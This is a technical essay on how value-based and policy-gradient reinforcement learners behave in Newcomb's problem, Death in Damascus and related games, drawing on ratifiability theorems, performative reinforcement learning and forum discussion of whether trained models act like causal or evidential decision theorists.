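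In Death in Damascus, whether randomizing helps depends on what Death can predict. Choosing a city by tossing a fair coin saves the traveller half of the time if Death knows only the traveller's policy, but it doesn't help if Death can foresee how the coin lands.

*Cheating Omega*, a post about beating Newcomb's predictor with dice, says that quantum dice would defeat any predictor but an ordinary computer algorithm might not, because a sufficiently advanced predictor can reproduce a pseudorandom sequence. Bell and colleagues' assumption is therefore reasonable for a predictor that has the program but not the random numbers it will use. A predictor with a complete copy of the machine's state would have both the program and the numbers.

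Policy-reading predictors also differ in how they respond to the probabilities they find. Bell and colleagues mostly assume that a small change in the policy changes the environment only slightly. They argue that a predictor may be unable to extract exact probabilities from source code but can always estimate them by running the program. A predictor that runs the program once and copies the result gives exactly the 10p and 10p + 5 above.

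Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box whenever p is greater than 0.5. A player with p = 0.6 always finds a full box and takes the extra 5 in 40% of rounds, for an average of 12. At p = 0.51 the average is 12.45. It keeps rising towards 12.5 as p falls towards 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 the box is empty and the average drops to 2.5. This environment therefore has no best policy, so no learner can find one. With the dollar amounts, a player with p just above 0.5 averages almost $500 more than one who always takes one box, and *Cheating Omega* calculates the same gain for quantum dice.

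### An early experiment with an action-reading predictor

In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen had learners play Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They worked on autonomous vehicles, including underwater ones, and argued that Newcomb's problem was the better model of a machine dealing with people.

Their learner used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that adds the value of the action the learner actually takes in the next state instead of the value of the best action there. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the chance of a random action 0.1. The experimenters repeated the 10,000-step run 50 times.

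The rewards ranged from −4,000 to −1,000, but the game is the one in Bell and colleagues' table, rescaled. Multiplying each of their rewards by 200 and subtracting 4,000 turns 0, 5, 10 and 15 into −4,000, −3,000, −2,000 and −1,000. This leaves the threshold at 0.75, and the learners switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at about that accuracy. The discount factor doesn't change the threshold in a game with one repeated choice, because it adds the same expected future reward to both actions.

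The switch can be gradual. At an accuracy of 0.8, one-boxing is better by only 200 on average, while the reward for either action can vary by 2,000 between rounds. A learner with a fixed learning rate will therefore sometimes estimate that two-boxing is better, which is a good reason to average over many runs.

The paper's expected-value formulas hold only if the prediction matches the action taken with a fixed probability, so the predictor was reading the action and the learners were solving an ordinary MDP. The experiment confirms that SARSA solves that MDP correctly. It can't show whether SARSA would take one box against a predictor who knows only its policy, or whether the learner treated its choice as evidence or as a cause.

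### Sharing the random numbers

A program usually gets its random numbers from a generator that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If the predictor has the same seed, its prediction can match the action even when the action is random.

Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes one box if the number is below p, with p = 0.5. A predictor with the same program and seed draws the same number and fills the box exactly when the program is about to take one box, so one-boxing always pays 10 and two-boxing always pays 5. A predictor with the same program but a different seed draws a different number, so one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10. The program and its policy are the same in both cases.

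The predictor can also use the learner's seed in a fraction c of rounds and a fresh one in the rest. One-boxing then averages 10c − 5 more than two-boxing, whatever p is, so it looks better when c is above one half. The shared seed also has to cover the learner's exploratory choices, because otherwise a learner that usually two-boxes will find the box empty on the rare occasions it tries one-boxing.

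A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned how deep the connection between reinforcement learning and CDT is. The commenter argued that training favours CDT's choices because, once the policy is fixed, a randomly drawn action is normally uncorrelated with anything in the environment. But if two copies in a prisoner's dilemma share their random draws, they always make the same move, so cooperating earns them more reward than defecting. The commenter expected such copies not to behave as CDT recommends, but acknowledged that this setup is unlike typical reinforcement learning or real-world practice.

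Showing the learner a random seed restores the correlation between its action and the prediction only if the seed determines the draw itself. In the comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, one person suggested giving each instance a random seed to read before the prediction, so that instances would differ in how likely they were to take one box. Another worked through a game that pays ten times the one-boxing probability, minus 1 if the learner takes one box. For any particular seed, the prediction is still only a probability, and taking both boxes still pays 1 more. A policy-gradient learner that can adjust its choice separately for each seed therefore moves towards two-boxing on all of them.

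Agents can set up shared randomness for themselves if they plan ahead. In *Cached correlated randomization*, two copies of Alice want to go to the same coffee shop without Bob finding them there. If they always go to one particular shop, Bob will go there too, and if each tosses a coin, they will miss each other half of the time. But if Alice stores a list of random numbers before the copies separate, both can follow the list, so they always meet and Bob has to guess. Similarly, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that without a shared source of randomness, programs that choose their moves by simulating each other can't sustain every outcome that is possible for programs that read each other's source code.

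### What the player knows and where it might be

If the predictor reads the player's policy, EDT's recommendation depends on how much the player knows about that policy. A player who knows p exactly learns nothing about the box from its action, so EDT favours two-boxing by 5, as CDT does.

The note on Kimi considers a player who is uncertain about p, using a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating loses the player 1 point and gives the copy 2. The boxes have the same ratio, since taking only one gives up 5 and a full box is worth 10. If the player thinks that p is either 0 or 1, taking one box shows that p is 1, so EDT compares 10 with 5 and recommends one box. If the player considers every value of p equally likely, taking one box raises the expected value of p from 1/2 to 2/3, and taking both lowers it to 1/3. One-boxing is then worth about 6.7 and two-boxing about 8.3, so EDT recommends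 both boxes. A learner that takes both boxes in this environment may therefore match both EDT and CDT.

CDT's recommendation can also change if the predictor works by simulating the player. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that the player should then give some probability to being the simulation. If a simulated player takes one box, the predictor fills the real box. Suppose the player cares about the real winnings and gives probability c to being simulated. One-boxing gains 10 if the player is simulated and loses 5 otherwise, so CDT recommends it when 10c > 5(1 − c), or c > 1/3.

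### What to record about an environment

Anyone who wants to attribute a decision theory to a learner should first write down:

- what the prediction depends on: the action taken, the action probabilities, earlier choices or the source code
- how accurate the prediction is, and what each combination of prediction and action pays
- whether the prediction comes before the action, and whether the action can influence later predictions
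- whether the predictor shares the learner's random numbers, including those behind its exploratory choices
- whether the predictor simulates the learner
- whether the environment changes gradually with the policy or jumps at some threshold
- what the learner remembers, and what it knows about its own policy
- whether the reward comes from the outcome itself or from an overseer's estimate of it

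## Working out what Q-learning and other value-based methods do

In Newcomb's problem with a policy-reading predictor, a player who takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average from one-boxing and 10p + 5 from two-boxing. A value-based learner estimates these two numbers and favours the action with the higher estimate. But its choices determine p, so the numbers change as it learns. Bell and colleagues used ratifiability to work out which policies such a learner can converge to.

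### Strong and weak ratifiability

Write q(a | π) for the average reward from action a when the agent's policy is π. If the environment has several states, q also includes discounted later rewards. Bell and colleagues define two kinds of ratifiability:

- A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest q(a | π) of all available actions.
- A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it uses have the same q(a | π).

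Weak ratifiability ignores actions that the policy never takes, so any policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing. But always one-boxing isn't strongly ratifiable, because at p = 1 it yields 10 and two-boxing would yield 15. A policy with p = 0.5 is neither weakly nor strongly ratifiable, because it takes both actions, and one-boxing yields 5 while two-boxing yields 10. Only always two-boxing is strongly ratifiable. At p = 0, it yields 5 and one-boxing would yield 0.

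The best policy can fail even the weak test. In one of the paper's examples, one action's reward is always 1 higher than the other's, but both rewards drop steeply as the policy moves away from an even mix. The best policy takes the higher-reward action only 50.5% of the time, because taking it more often would lower both rewards too much.

### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

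The paper's main result, Theorem 2, applies to learners that meet two conditions:

- Greedy in the limit: the probability of taking an action whose estimate is clearly below the highest one shrinks to zero.
- Accurate in the limit: if the learner's policy converges to π, its estimates converge to the true values q(a | π).

If the policy of such a learner converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the learner visits infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction. In Newcomb's problem it goes like this:

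1. Suppose the learner's probability of one-boxing converges to 1.
2. Its estimates are accurate in the limit, so they converge to 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing.
3. From some round onwards, the estimate for two-boxing is therefore at least 2.5 higher than the one for one-boxing.
4. The learner is greedy in the limit, so its probability of one-boxing shrinks to 0, which contradicts step 1.

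The same argument rules out every other p above 0, because two-boxing always yields 5 more. At p = 0 the estimates converge to 0 and 5, so two-boxing has the higher estimate and there is no contradiction.

Accuracy is the harder condition to meet. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and SARSA meet it if the learner stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action and has a suitable learning rate, and if the environment changes continuously with the policy. A rate of 1/n for the nth update of each value is suitable, and makes the estimate a running average. A fixed rate of 0.1 is unsuitable because each random reward keeps moving the estimate by a tenth of the difference between the two.

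A learner that stops trying an action may never correct its estimate of that action's value. For example, a learner that starts with estimates of 10 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and never explores, will take one box forever. Theorem 5 covers such learners because it requires accurate estimates only for actions that the learner tries infinitely often. It shows that they can converge only to weakly ratifiable policies, which include one-boxing. So the claim that a Q-learner can settle only on two-boxing assumes that the learner never stops exploring.

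Theorem 3 shows that every continuous environment has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof holds the environment's responses to any given policy fixed, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with at least one best policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is among the best policies for the decision process it produces. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who is more likely to stay than to flee would do better to flee, and vice versa. If staying and fleeing are equally likely, both cities are equally good, so tossing a fair coin is ratifiable.

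Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the traveller's probability of staying there is at least 0.5, and to Aleppo otherwise. Then fleeing is better at 0.5 and above, and staying is better below 0.5, so no policy is ratifiable.

### A learner can settle on a poor policy

In the coordination game, two players each choose a or b. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. The learner's opponent draws its action from the learner's own policy. If the learner chooses a with probability p, then a pays 2p on average and b pays 1 − p. Three policies are strongly ratifiable:

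- always choosing a, which earns 2
- always choosing b, which earns 1
- choosing a with probability 1/3, which makes both actions pay 2/3

Bell and colleagues note that in symmetric games of this kind, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but both may gain by changing together.

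A learner is unlikely to stay at the mixed policy, because if p rises slightly above 1/3, a becomes the better action and p rises further. But it can easily settle on b. If it usually chooses b, its opponent does too, and the learner's occasional trials of a almost always get no reward. Its estimates are then accurate, but it gets half the reward it could. Theorem 2 doesn't determine which ratifiable policy a learner will reach. That can depend on its initial estimates and on luck in the first few rounds.

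### Learners that never settle

A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small and usually shrinks over time. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, but an ε-greedy learner always gives its preferred city probability 1 − ε, so it can't converge to any policy if it keeps exploring.

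Suppose the learner currently prefers Damascus. Death almost always goes there too, so the estimate for Damascus falls, while occasional trips to Aleppo earn a reward of 10. The learner soon comes to prefer Aleppo, and the same thing happens there. Over a long run, it may spend half of its time in each city, just as a coin-tosser would. But Death knows which city the learner currently prefers, so with ε = 0.01 the learner survives about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-tosser.

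A softmax learner can do better because it can mix its actions. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is a temperature that falls over time. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly, and at a low one it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. It can keep mixing as T falls only if its estimates draw closer together. With two actions, it chooses the one with the higher estimate twice as often as the other when the estimates differ by about 0.69T.

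Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo is 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. This is also the best policy, with an expected reward of 6.67. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−k), so a larger k means faster cooling, and ran each learner for 5,000 rounds. They counted a run as converged if its final estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5, a threshold between Aleppo's value under the ratifiable policy (6.67) and its value to a learner that always goes there (5).

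They ran the learner 20,000 times for each k at intervals of 0.025, and 510,000 times for each k at intervals of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. A kink consistently appeared at k = 0.5 in the graph of the convergence rate, and they believe it is not an artefact.

The cooling rate strongly affects how much the learner explores. If k = 0.3, the temperature is 0.078 by round 5,000, and 22% of the time the learner still takes an action that looks 0.1 worse. If k = 0.5, the temperature is 0.014, and the learner takes that action less than once in a thousand rounds. A learner that cools too quickly can therefore get stuck with a bad estimate.

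Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. In the Repellor Problem, constructed by Bell and colleagues, the only ratifiable policy is to mix three actions equally, but the rewards push a learner away from this policy when it gets close. The reward for each action is the probability of the next action in a cycle, plus a bonus that grows with the action's own probability. The bonus applies only when all three probabilities exceed 1/4. Near the even mix, it is about five times the action's probability. If the most likely action is one percentage point more likely than the least likely, its bonus is about 0.05 higher, while the rest of its reward can be at most 0.01 lower. The learner therefore comes to favour it even more. Bell and colleagues proved that a softmax learner that explores forever as its temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges in this problem.

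Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is a simpler game in which learners also seem unable to settle. The opponent chooses moves with the learner's own probabilities, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five softmax runs, the probability of playing rock didn't settle. In five ε-greedy runs with ε = 0.01, the learners switched between moves at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game, and that for ε-greedy learners even the share of rounds spent on each move never converges.

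| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Average reward | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 5 | Take one box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Toss a fair coin | 5 | Toss a fair coin | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 |
| Coordination game | Always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | 2; 1; 0.67 | Always a | 2 |
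| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move with probability 1/3 | −3 | Always the same move | 0 |

Failing to converge isn't always bad for the learner. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the ratifiable policy loses 3 points a round on average. An ε-greedy learner and its opponent both almost always play the learner's current favourite move, so most rounds are draws. With ε = 0.01, the learner loses only about 0.09 points a round.

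### A learner that keeps returning to one-boxing

A learner that can't converge to one-boxing may still take one box in most rounds. The following calculation illustrates this but isn't a published result. Suppose an ε-greedy Q-learner has a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and currently values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 9.9. In each round, the predictor reads the learner's current policy but can't foresee its exploratory choices.

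| Choice | Usual payoff | Value of one-boxing afterwards | Value of two-boxing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | | 10 | 9.9 |
| Takes both boxes as an experiment | 15 | 10 | 10.41 |
| Takes both boxes because they now look better | 5 | 10 | 9.87 |
| Takes one box because it looks better again | 10 | 10 | 9.87 |

The experiment pays 15 because the predictor expected one-boxing, and this raises the value of two-boxing to 9.9 + 0.1 × (15 − 9.9) = 10.41. Two-boxing now has the higher value, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty in the next round. Taking both boxes then pays 5, which lowers the value of two-boxing to 10.41 + 0.1 × (5 − 10.41) = 9.87. The learner goes back to one-boxing until its next experiment.

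If the payoffs stay as in the table, this cycle continues indefinitely. The value of two-boxing eventually alternates between about 9.74 and 10.26, so each experiment lifts it above 10 and one more round of two-boxing brings it back down. If the learner experiments with two-boxing in one round out of twenty, it takes one box about 90% of the time.

A learner that starts with both values at zero can behave differently. If it breaks the tie in favour of two-boxing, it keeps taking both boxes, because two-boxing pays 5 and experiments with one-boxing usually pay nothing. If it breaks the tie in favour of one-boxing, it will probably reach the cycle above. But if it experiments with two-boxing straight after the first round, the value of two-boxing rises to 1.5 while the value of one-boxing is still 1. The learner then switches to two-boxing and stays there, because the value of two-boxing keeps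 rising towards 5.

Three further theorems by Bell and colleagues help check whether such a cycle is possible in the long run. They concern the share of rounds a learner spends on each action as its exploration fades.

By Theorem 7, if these shares converge, every action whose share doesn't shrink to zero must yield the same reward when the learner takes it habitually. Habitual one-boxing yields 10 and habitual two-boxing yields 5, so once exploration has faded, the shares can converge only to all one-boxing or all two-boxing, not to a split such as 90–10.

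For learners that keep a lasting mix of actions, Theorem 8 requires that for each action in the mix, some other action gives at least as much reward when the learner tries it. Otherwise the learner could stay with one action forever. This requirement doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, because Theorem 7 already rules out a lasting mix there. Death in Damascus meets both requirements, because a learner that habitually goes to either city gets 0 and would get 10 by going to the other.

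Theorem 9 covers actions that the learner keeps trying but with a frequency that shrinks to zero. If the learner mostly tries such an action while it has its usual habits, the action must either give no more reward than a habit when the learner tries it, or give less than the habits do once it becomes a habit itself. Two-boxing gives a reward of 15 when a habitual one-boxer tries it but only 5 as a habit, so it meets the second condition. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner whose frequency of one-boxing approaches 100%.

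This could happen if the learner used running averages instead of a fixed learning rate. Two-boxing pays 15 as an experiment and 5 as a habit, so when its average is close to 10, about one habitual round cancels each experiment. As experiments become rarer, so do the habitual rounds of two-boxing. The learner can then take one box in nearly every round, even though its policy never converges because it keeps switching briefly to two-boxing.

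Economists have found the same kind of cycle while studying whether pricing algorithms can collude. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two ε-greedy Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. When both cooperate, experiments with defection earn high rewards, so one learner starts to defect and the other soon follows. Mutual defection earns low rewards, but neither learner tries cooperation often enough to learn how little it earns against a defector. Their estimates of cooperation's value therefore stay high, and they return to it together.

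Banchio and Mantegazza proved that such cooperation can persist if the learners start with identical values, take very small steps and don't explore too much. A policy-reading predictor acts like an identical second learner, because it draws its prediction from the learner's probabilities. With Newcomb payoffs of 0, 5, 10 and 15, the critical exploration rate is about 29% by their formula. If the learner acts at random in 10% of rounds, it can prefer one-boxing about 94% of the time. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) criticises analyses of this kind for oversimplifying Q-learning by replacing its random updates with expected ones. But Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated the ordinary algorithm, and their formula closely matched the share of time it spent cooperating.

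These cycles may not last forever. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, kept the learning rate fixed and let exploration fade. Two ε-greedy learners always ended up defecting, whereas softmax learners could end up cooperating, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate. Mutual defection is harder for ε-greedy learners to leave than mutual cooperation because both have to try cooperating in the same round, while one learner trying defection can be enough to disrupt cooperation.

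The same asymmetry exists in Newcomb's problem. A habitual two-boxer that acts at random in 10% of rounds will try one-boxing and find a full box only about once in 400 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs seven full boxes in a row from such trials to raise the value of one-boxing from 0 to above 5. A learner in the one-boxing cycle, however, may happen to one-box several times during its brief spells of two-boxing, find the box empty each time and lose its high estimate of one-boxing's value. The learner in the table could therefore take one box for a very long time and then get stuck two-boxing.

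For a learner that never stops exploring, it's often more useful to ask how much time it spends on each action than whether it converges. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) takes this approach and shows that learners that remember the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can spend most of their time on cooperative strategies, even though exploration keeps disrupting those strategies.

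### Whether these learners are causal or ratificationist

The best argument for calling Q-learning causal comes from Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the player's policy. If a learner that keeps exploring settles at all there, it settles on two-boxing, as CDT recommends. But EDT also recommends two-boxing to a player who knows their own policy, so settling on two-boxing isn't evidence that the learner follows CDT rather than this version of EDT.

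Ordinary Q-learning also behaves differently from a learner that makes CDT's comparison. After each round, a learner could update its values for both actions, using the payoff that the action it didn't take would have produced with the same prediction. This holds the contents of the box fixed, as CDT does. Suppose such a learner starts with the values in the table, 10 and 9.9, and takes one box. It finds the box full and raises the value of two-boxing to 10.41. It then takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, so it lowers two-boxing to 9.87 and one-boxing to 9. Two-boxing stays ahead and its lead grows towards 5, whereas the ordinary Q-learner would have returned to one-boxing.

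Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners that update both actions in this way learn the dominant action, the one with the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identified a broader class of learners that almost never use dominated strategies when they play each other. They contrast these with Q-learners, which had colluded in earlier simulations. CDT's preference for dominant actions therefore describes some learning algorithms quite well, but not ordinary Q-learning.

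CDT also describes value-based learners poorly in other environments. Against a sufficiently accurate action-reading predictor, one-boxing has the higher average reward, so it is ratifiable and a value-based learner comes to favour it. But CDT recommends two-boxing if the predictor fills the box before the choice. In the coordination game, CDT makes no recommendation until we specify what the player believes about the opponent.

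"Ratificationist" is therefore a better label than "CDT" for the policies these learners can settle on. It covers one-boxing against an accurate action-reading predictor, two-boxing against a policy-reading one, and all the ratifiable policies in the coordination game. It also doesn't imply that the learner distinguishes causes from evidence, a distinction its running averages don't make.

Philosophers also associate ratifiability with EDT. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which a follower of EDT deliberates about Newcomb's problem. The deliberator moves towards whichever choice currently looks better, and as they become more certain what they will do, their choice provides less evidence about the box. They can end up certain that they will two-box, or still uncertain, with both choices looking equally good. In the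 second case, leaning further towards one-boxing makes two-boxing look better, and leaning towards two-boxing makes one-boxing look better. The Q-learner's cycle works similarly, except that the Q-learner learns from payoffs, while a deliberator can adjust before choosing.

The label still needs qualifying, because a learner that stops exploring may settle on a policy that is only weakly ratifiable, and one that keeps exploring may never settle. The Q-learner in the table can't converge to one-boxing, but it takes one box about 90% of the time while the cycle lasts.

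## Working out what policy-gradient methods do

In Newcomb's problem, a policy-gradient learner learns to two-box against a predictor that reads its policy, even though one-boxing has higher expected reward. This happens because the standard update follows only part of the gradient of expected reward. A Q-learner can keep returning to one-boxing because it stores an old, high estimate of what one-boxing pays, but a policy-gradient learner stores no such estimates.

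### The two parts of the gradient

Write q(a | π) again for the average reward from action a under policy π. In a problem with one state, the expected reward is:

> J = Σ π(a) × q(a | π)

In an ordinary Markov decision process with one state, q stays the same when the policy changes. In a Newcomb-like decision process, π(a) and q both change, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

> Action term: Σ ∇π(a) × q(a | π)
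>
> Response term: Σ π(a) × ∇q(a | π)

The action term measures the effect of drawing some actions more often while the environment stays as it is. The response term measures the effect of the environment's reaction to the new policy. In Newcomb's problem with rewards of 0, 5, 10 and 15, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, where p is the probability of one-boxing. If p rises:

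> Action term: 10p − (10p + 5) = −5
>
> Response term: p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = +10
>
> True slope: −5 + 10 = +5

This agrees with the average reward of 5 + 5p. More one-boxing pays more, but only because the predictor responds to it.

The standard estimator, REINFORCE, keeps only the action term. It uses the identity ∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a) to write this term as an average of r × ∇log π(a) over the rounds played. A learner can estimate this average from its own actions and rewards, without a model of the environment. REINFORCE omits the response term because a round's reward carries no information about what the predictor would have done under another policy.

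Suppose a single parameter θ sets the policy through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇log π is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing, and the average update, before multiplying by the learning rate, is:

> p × 10p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × (10p + 5) × p = −5p(1 − p)

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learner that starts at p = 0.9 and always makes the average update reaches p = 0.5 after about 27 updates and p = 0.1 after about 53. Its average reward falls from 9.5 to 7.5 and then to 5.5. Getting from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 190 more updates, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0.

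In the comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, one person argued that training which lowers the average reward must be badly broken. Another replied that if stronger chess players draw more often, a model that trains against itself will win a smaller share of its games as it improves, even though it would beat its earlier self. Similarly, each average update in Newcomb's problem produces a policy that would earn more against the old predictions, but it earns less because the predictions change too.

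Individual updates can differ greatly from the average update. At p = 0.99, the learner one-boxes in 99 rounds out of 100, and most of these rounds nudge p upwards because the reward is positive. The downward push comes almost entirely from the one round in which it two-boxes. A learner that happens not to two-box for a long time can therefore become almost certain to one-box. A commenter who derived the drift towards two-boxing ruled this out by keeping p between 0.001 and 0.999.

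### Baselines and PPO

Practical algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline b from the reward. If b doesn't depend on the action just taken, its average contribution to the update is zero:

> b × [p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p] = 0

At p = 0.9, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 14. With a baseline of 9.5, one-boxing comes out 0.5 below it and two-boxing 4.5 above it. The average update is −0.45 with or without the baseline.

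Group-relative methods such as GRPO, which developers use to train language models, take the average reward of a group of attempts as the baseline. As one commenter worried, this makes a group in which everyone cooperates indistinguishable from one in which everyone defects, and neither produces an update. At p = 0.9, about 19% of groups of 16 consist entirely of one-boxers. Without a baseline, these groups would push the learner towards one-boxing, but groups with several two-boxers would push it further the other way. Including each reward in its own group's average makes the average update one sixteenth smaller but doesn't change its direction.

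A commenter on the Redwood Research blog suspected that baselines matter more than this, but the commenter's example doesn't show that they do. In it, a learner plays prisoner's dilemmas against twins that follow its policy to different degrees, and it knows the degree each time. It earns more in the games where it cooperates with a close twin, so training without a baseline might seem to encourage cooperation. Within any one game, however, the learner gets the benefit of a cooperative twin whichever action it draws, so that benefit cancels out of the average update just as b does. If the learner is already certain to cooperate in a game, ∇log π is zero and the game produces no update.

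Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) differs from REINFORCE mainly in reusing each batch of rounds for several updates. To allow for the change in policy since the batch, it multiplies each result by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This corrects for how often the new policy would draw each action, but not for how the predictor would respond to it. Suppose the learner collected a batch at p = 0.9 and considers moving to p = 0.8:

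> PPO's estimate: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10
>
> True average: 5 + 5 × 0.8 = 9

The learner currently averages 9.5, so the move looks like an improvement but is a loss. PPO also limits how far the ratio can usefully move, often to 20% either way, which makes each step towards two-boxing smaller.

### When the missing term matters

In the following table, p is the probability of one-boxing, of staying in Damascus, or of choosing a in the coordination game.

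| Environment | Action term | Response term | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, policy-reading predictor | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Newcomb's problem, 90% accurate action-reading predictor | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Death in Damascus | 10 − 20p | 10 − 20p | 20 − 40p |
| Coordination game | 3p − 1 | 3p − 1 | 6p − 2 |

When the predictor reads the agent's action, REINFORCE follows the whole gradient and learns to take one box. In Death in Damascus, it follows only the action term, which is half the size of the true slope but always has the same sign. The learner therefore drifts towards the best policy, which is to toss a fair coin. An ε-greedy Q-learner can't settle on that policy.

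The coordination game shows that even following the full gradient doesn't guarantee the best policy. Below p = 1/3, both terms push the learner towards always choosing b, which gives a reward of 1, although always choosing a would give 2. A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and a learner that usually chooses b would have to pass through worse policies before it reached the policy of always choosing a.

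### What researchers have proved

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to future work. The 2026 forum discussion contains a derivation for Newcomb's problem like the one above. Research on performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the environment, has produced some more general proofs. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) credit Bell and colleagues with the first such setting.

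This field distinguishes two goals. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment that it brings about. In a problem with one state, this is the same as being strongly ratifiable. A policy is performatively optimal if it has the highest reward once the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner that takes gradient steps on a modified objective converges to a stable policy, assuming, among other things, that the environment does not react too sharply to policy changes. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, removed this assumption about the environment for one kind of stability by studying the whole sequence of policies instead of the last one.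 The learner uses Hedge, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × q(a | π)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In Newcomb's problem with η = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of one-boxing by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so a learner that starts with nine-to-one odds of one-boxing is more likely to two-box after five rounds.

Mandal measures stability by how much more a rival policy would have earned in the environments that the learner's policies produced. The rival "does not receive its own performative effect", so this comparison leaves out the response term. In Newcomb's problem, the best rival always takes both boxes, and its advantage is 5 times the learner's average p. Mandal proves that this advantage shrinks to zero at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the average p also goes to zero. The result holds even if the environment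 changes abruptly at a threshold. With several states, the result covers only a weaker, local kind of stability, and Mandal constructs an environment in which no mixture of policies is fully stable.

This falls just short of a proof for policy-gradient learners. Hedge uses the value of every action in each round, whereas REINFORCE learns only from the action it took. For a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action, Hedge is equivalent to the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) analyses the natural policy gradient for several learners whose environment responds to all their policies. None of these results directly covers PPO with a large neural network.

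*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods reach stable but suboptimal policies because they hold the environment fixed at each step. Basu and colleagues instead add the missing effects to the gradient, with one term for how rewards shift with the policy and another for how transitions shift. Their opening example is a bank whose approval rate gradually changes the credit scores of future applicants. A bank that chooses its approval threshold for today's applicants gets a different average return from one that allows for this change.

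The drawback is that the learner must estimate how the environment responds by observing it under different policies. In Newcomb's problem, it could play many rounds at p = 0.5 and many at p = 0.6, and find average rewards of 7.5 and 8. Basu and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets near an optimal policy, but the bound is loose. It allows a shortfall of about 1/(1 − γ), which is the total discounted value of a reward of 1 in every round.

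### Is PPO causal or evidential?

In the comments on the Kimi note, one person wrote that GRPO leads to CDT but "PPO creates EDT though". Another disagreed, pointing out that all the rounds in a large batch come from the same weights and so have the same p. The action is then uncorrelated with the prediction within the batch, so two-boxing earns more. The first person replied that training was then using a "tickle defense".

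The tickle defence is the argument that a smoker who has noticed the craving learns nothing more about the gene by smoking. In PPO's case, p corresponds to the craving. Once p is known, one-boxing averages 10p and two-boxing averages 10p + 5, whether one conditions on the action or intervenes to set it.

The first commenter thought that PPO is evidential but two-boxes because it conditions on its own policy. The second thought it is simply causal, suspected that they disagreed mostly about terminology, and asked for a game in which PPO departs from CDT. The first had been thinking of rewards assigned by another model, and conceded that PPO is causal when the rewards come straight from the payoff matrix.

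The concession was unnecessary, because such games exist. One is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that shares the learner's random seed and fills the box before the learner acts. The action term is then +5, so PPO moves towards one-boxing. CDT recommends two-boxing, because forcing a different action would not change what is in the box. EDT recommends one-boxing to a player who knows p but not the next random number.

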